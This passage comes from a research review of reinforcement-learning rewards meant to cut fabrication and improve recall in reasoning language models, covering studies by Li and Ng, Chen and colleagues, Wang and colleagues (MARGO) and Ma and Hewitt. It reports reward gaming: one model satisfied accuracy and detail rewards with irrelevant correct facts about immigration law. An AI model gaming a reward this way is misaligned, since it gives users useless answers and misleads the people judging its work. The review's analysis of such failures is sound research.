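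*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes furthest in separating recall from abstention, because it tests models both when they may abstain and when they must answer. Its training reward is based on checking responses against retrieved documents. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of questions about entities of widely varying fame, and mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong. Its accuracy held up, apparently because the training also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Without such a penalty, a reward that treats "I don't know" as no worse than a correct answer would give a model little reason to answer anything.

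### Rewarding true claims

Li and Ng wanted to avoid rewarding false reasoning when the final answer was correct. They split each trace into sentences, and a separate model compared every sentence with Wikipedia passages chosen for the question. A sentence scored 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 if they did neither, as with "wait". Li and Ng added the average of these scores to the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one.

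They also applied the scores to individual sentences within each response. Ordinary training makes all the words of an above-average response more likely. Their version makes contradicted sentences less likely even in above-average responses, and supported sentences more likely even in below-average ones. The method doesn't explicitly reward abstaining, but it gives the model some incentive to hold back, because a response that makes no claims can't lose points for false ones.

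The training used 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and the share of correct choices on HaluEval rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. The baseline model had no reinforcement learning, so these gains include whatever ordinary training would have achieved. HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA, which also supplied part of the training data. A comparison with the same training without the sentence scores is better evidence, and that version did worse on HaluEval throughout. But HaluEval doesn't let the model abstain, and the TruthfulQA figure doesn't separate truthful answers from cautious ones, so the tests can't show whether the model recalled more or claimed less.

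Chen and colleagues did count claims, in long answers such as biographies. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on its own most accurate reasoned responses, and then applied reinforcement learning with this reward:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\cdot[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

Here *T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number of those claims that a web search supports. The last term is *μ* if a language model prefers the answer to the starting model's answer, and 0 otherwise. With 10 supported and 10 unsupported claims, the first term is 10/21, or 0.48. Leaving out the unsupported claims raises it to 10/11, or 0.91.

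The second term, detail, is needed because a model can raise its precision by saying less. The third, relevance, was added because models learned to satisfy the first two with irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had no details of his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The response was accurate and detailed but nearly useless. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and detail but not relevance, precision rose to 74.5%, but the judge in their final evaluation preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in only 36.9% of cases.

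The main model used the relevance term and set *λ* to zero. Averaged over six sets of prompts, precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Unsupported claims per response fell from 22.1 to 10.8, and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0. The judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. The rise in supported claims could come from better recall or from the model choosing safer facts to mention.

However, this reward gives the model no incentive to abstain when it knows nothing about a person. A refusal makes no claims and scores 0/1 on the first term, while a biography with ten invented claims scores 0/11, so both get zero. The judge's term could even favor the biography, because the judge rates quality and relevance and may prefer an answer with some content. The researchers report no abstention rate, and their biography prompts include no invented people.

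### Rewarding better recall

The method that Wang and colleagues call MARGO addresses the correct answers that Qwen3 models lose by thinking. For each training question, the model writes six responses with thinking on and two with it off, and training compares all eight. Let *R* be the reward of one thinking response, $\mu_T$ and $\mu_N$ the average rewards with and without thinking, and *α* the share of responses with thinking, here 0.75. Before normalisation, the score of the thinking response is

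$$(R-\mu_T)+(1-\alpha)(\mu_T-\mu_N)$$

The first part compares the response with other thinking responses, as ordinary training does. The second lowers the response's score if thinking does worse than answering directly. Suppose the model gets a question right 40% of the time when it thinks and 80% of the time when it answers directly. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, the average rewards are −0.2 and 0.6, so every thinking response loses 0.2.

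That uniform deduction can't be the whole mechanism. The probabilities of all possible traces must add up to one, so deducting the same amount from every thinking trace's reward cancels out on average. The benefit probably comes from questions on which all six thinking responses fail. In ordinary training, these responses have no effect because they all earn the same reward. But one correct direct answer in the group puts all six below average, so training makes the model less likely to produce what they contain.

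With thinking on, average accuracy over six sets of factual questions rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data reached only 23.3% and 27.9%. The gain disappeared when the researchers trained the 4B model on random questions instead of ones where the thinking and non-thinking modes clearly differed.

Abstentions and wrong answers both earned −1, so the training gave the models no reason to decline a question. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 4.1% to 10.0% in the smaller model. These models probably abstained little before training, since Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B got over 90% of SimpleQA wrong without an instruction to abstain. If so, most of the new correct answers replaced fabricated ones, and better recall reduced fabrication by a few points. But Wang and colleagues report only accuracy,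 so the remaining 90% could include more guesses than before.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained recall more directly. They found that adding "think step by step" to the prompt slightly improved four reasoning models on trivia but did not consistently help in mathematics. They inferred that training on mathematics had left recall underdeveloped, so they trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA. The reward was 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a response that contained the answer and 0 for anything else, with a small penalty for bad formatting.

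The training raised accuracy from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct traces gave smaller gains, to 63.8% and 31.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant. These results would be expected if the training improves access to stored facts and SimpleQA mostly asks about facts the model never stored.

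The main results don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so it is unknown how the training changed either. This is a concern because the reward gave nothing for abstaining. If the model came to abstain less, its hallucination ratio could have risen along with its accuracy, as happened from o1 to o3 on PersonQA. In many of the cases that the training fixed, the model named the correct answer earlier in the trace instead of reasoning more deeply, and Ma and Hewitt remark that it sometimes seems just to guess better. If it also guessed more often about things it had never learned, it could fabricate more about them even while answering more trivia questions correctly.

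### Trace length after the change of reward

In the small models studied here, at least, longer reasoning did not necessarily raise the rate of false claims. Li and Ng found that models trained with and without the sentence scores wrote responses of similar length, but those trained with the scores had a higher share of supported reasoning. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning traces and answers both grew sharply early in training and then levelled off, and the final model made half as many unsupported claims as the original.

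Neither result is about abstention, and the traces were not especially long by R1's standards. Li and Ng limited responses to 2,048 tokens during training. In KnowRL, which does count abstentions, responses became much shorter during training. Ren and colleagues interpret this as the model cutting off pointless speculation about facts it doesn't know. That may well be right, since a model that declines early has less to write, but the reward and the response length changed together.

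None of the studies tested invented names. The nearest substitute is SimpleQA for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which answered so few questions correctly that almost all of them must have covered things it had not learned or could not recall. After KnowRL training, it still attempted 178 of the 300 questions and got 173 wrong. Counting only the reward for the answer, those attempts would have earned an average of about −0.9, while refusing would have earned 1. The Skywork model's refusals had levelled off during training, so more of the same training would probably not have closed the gap.
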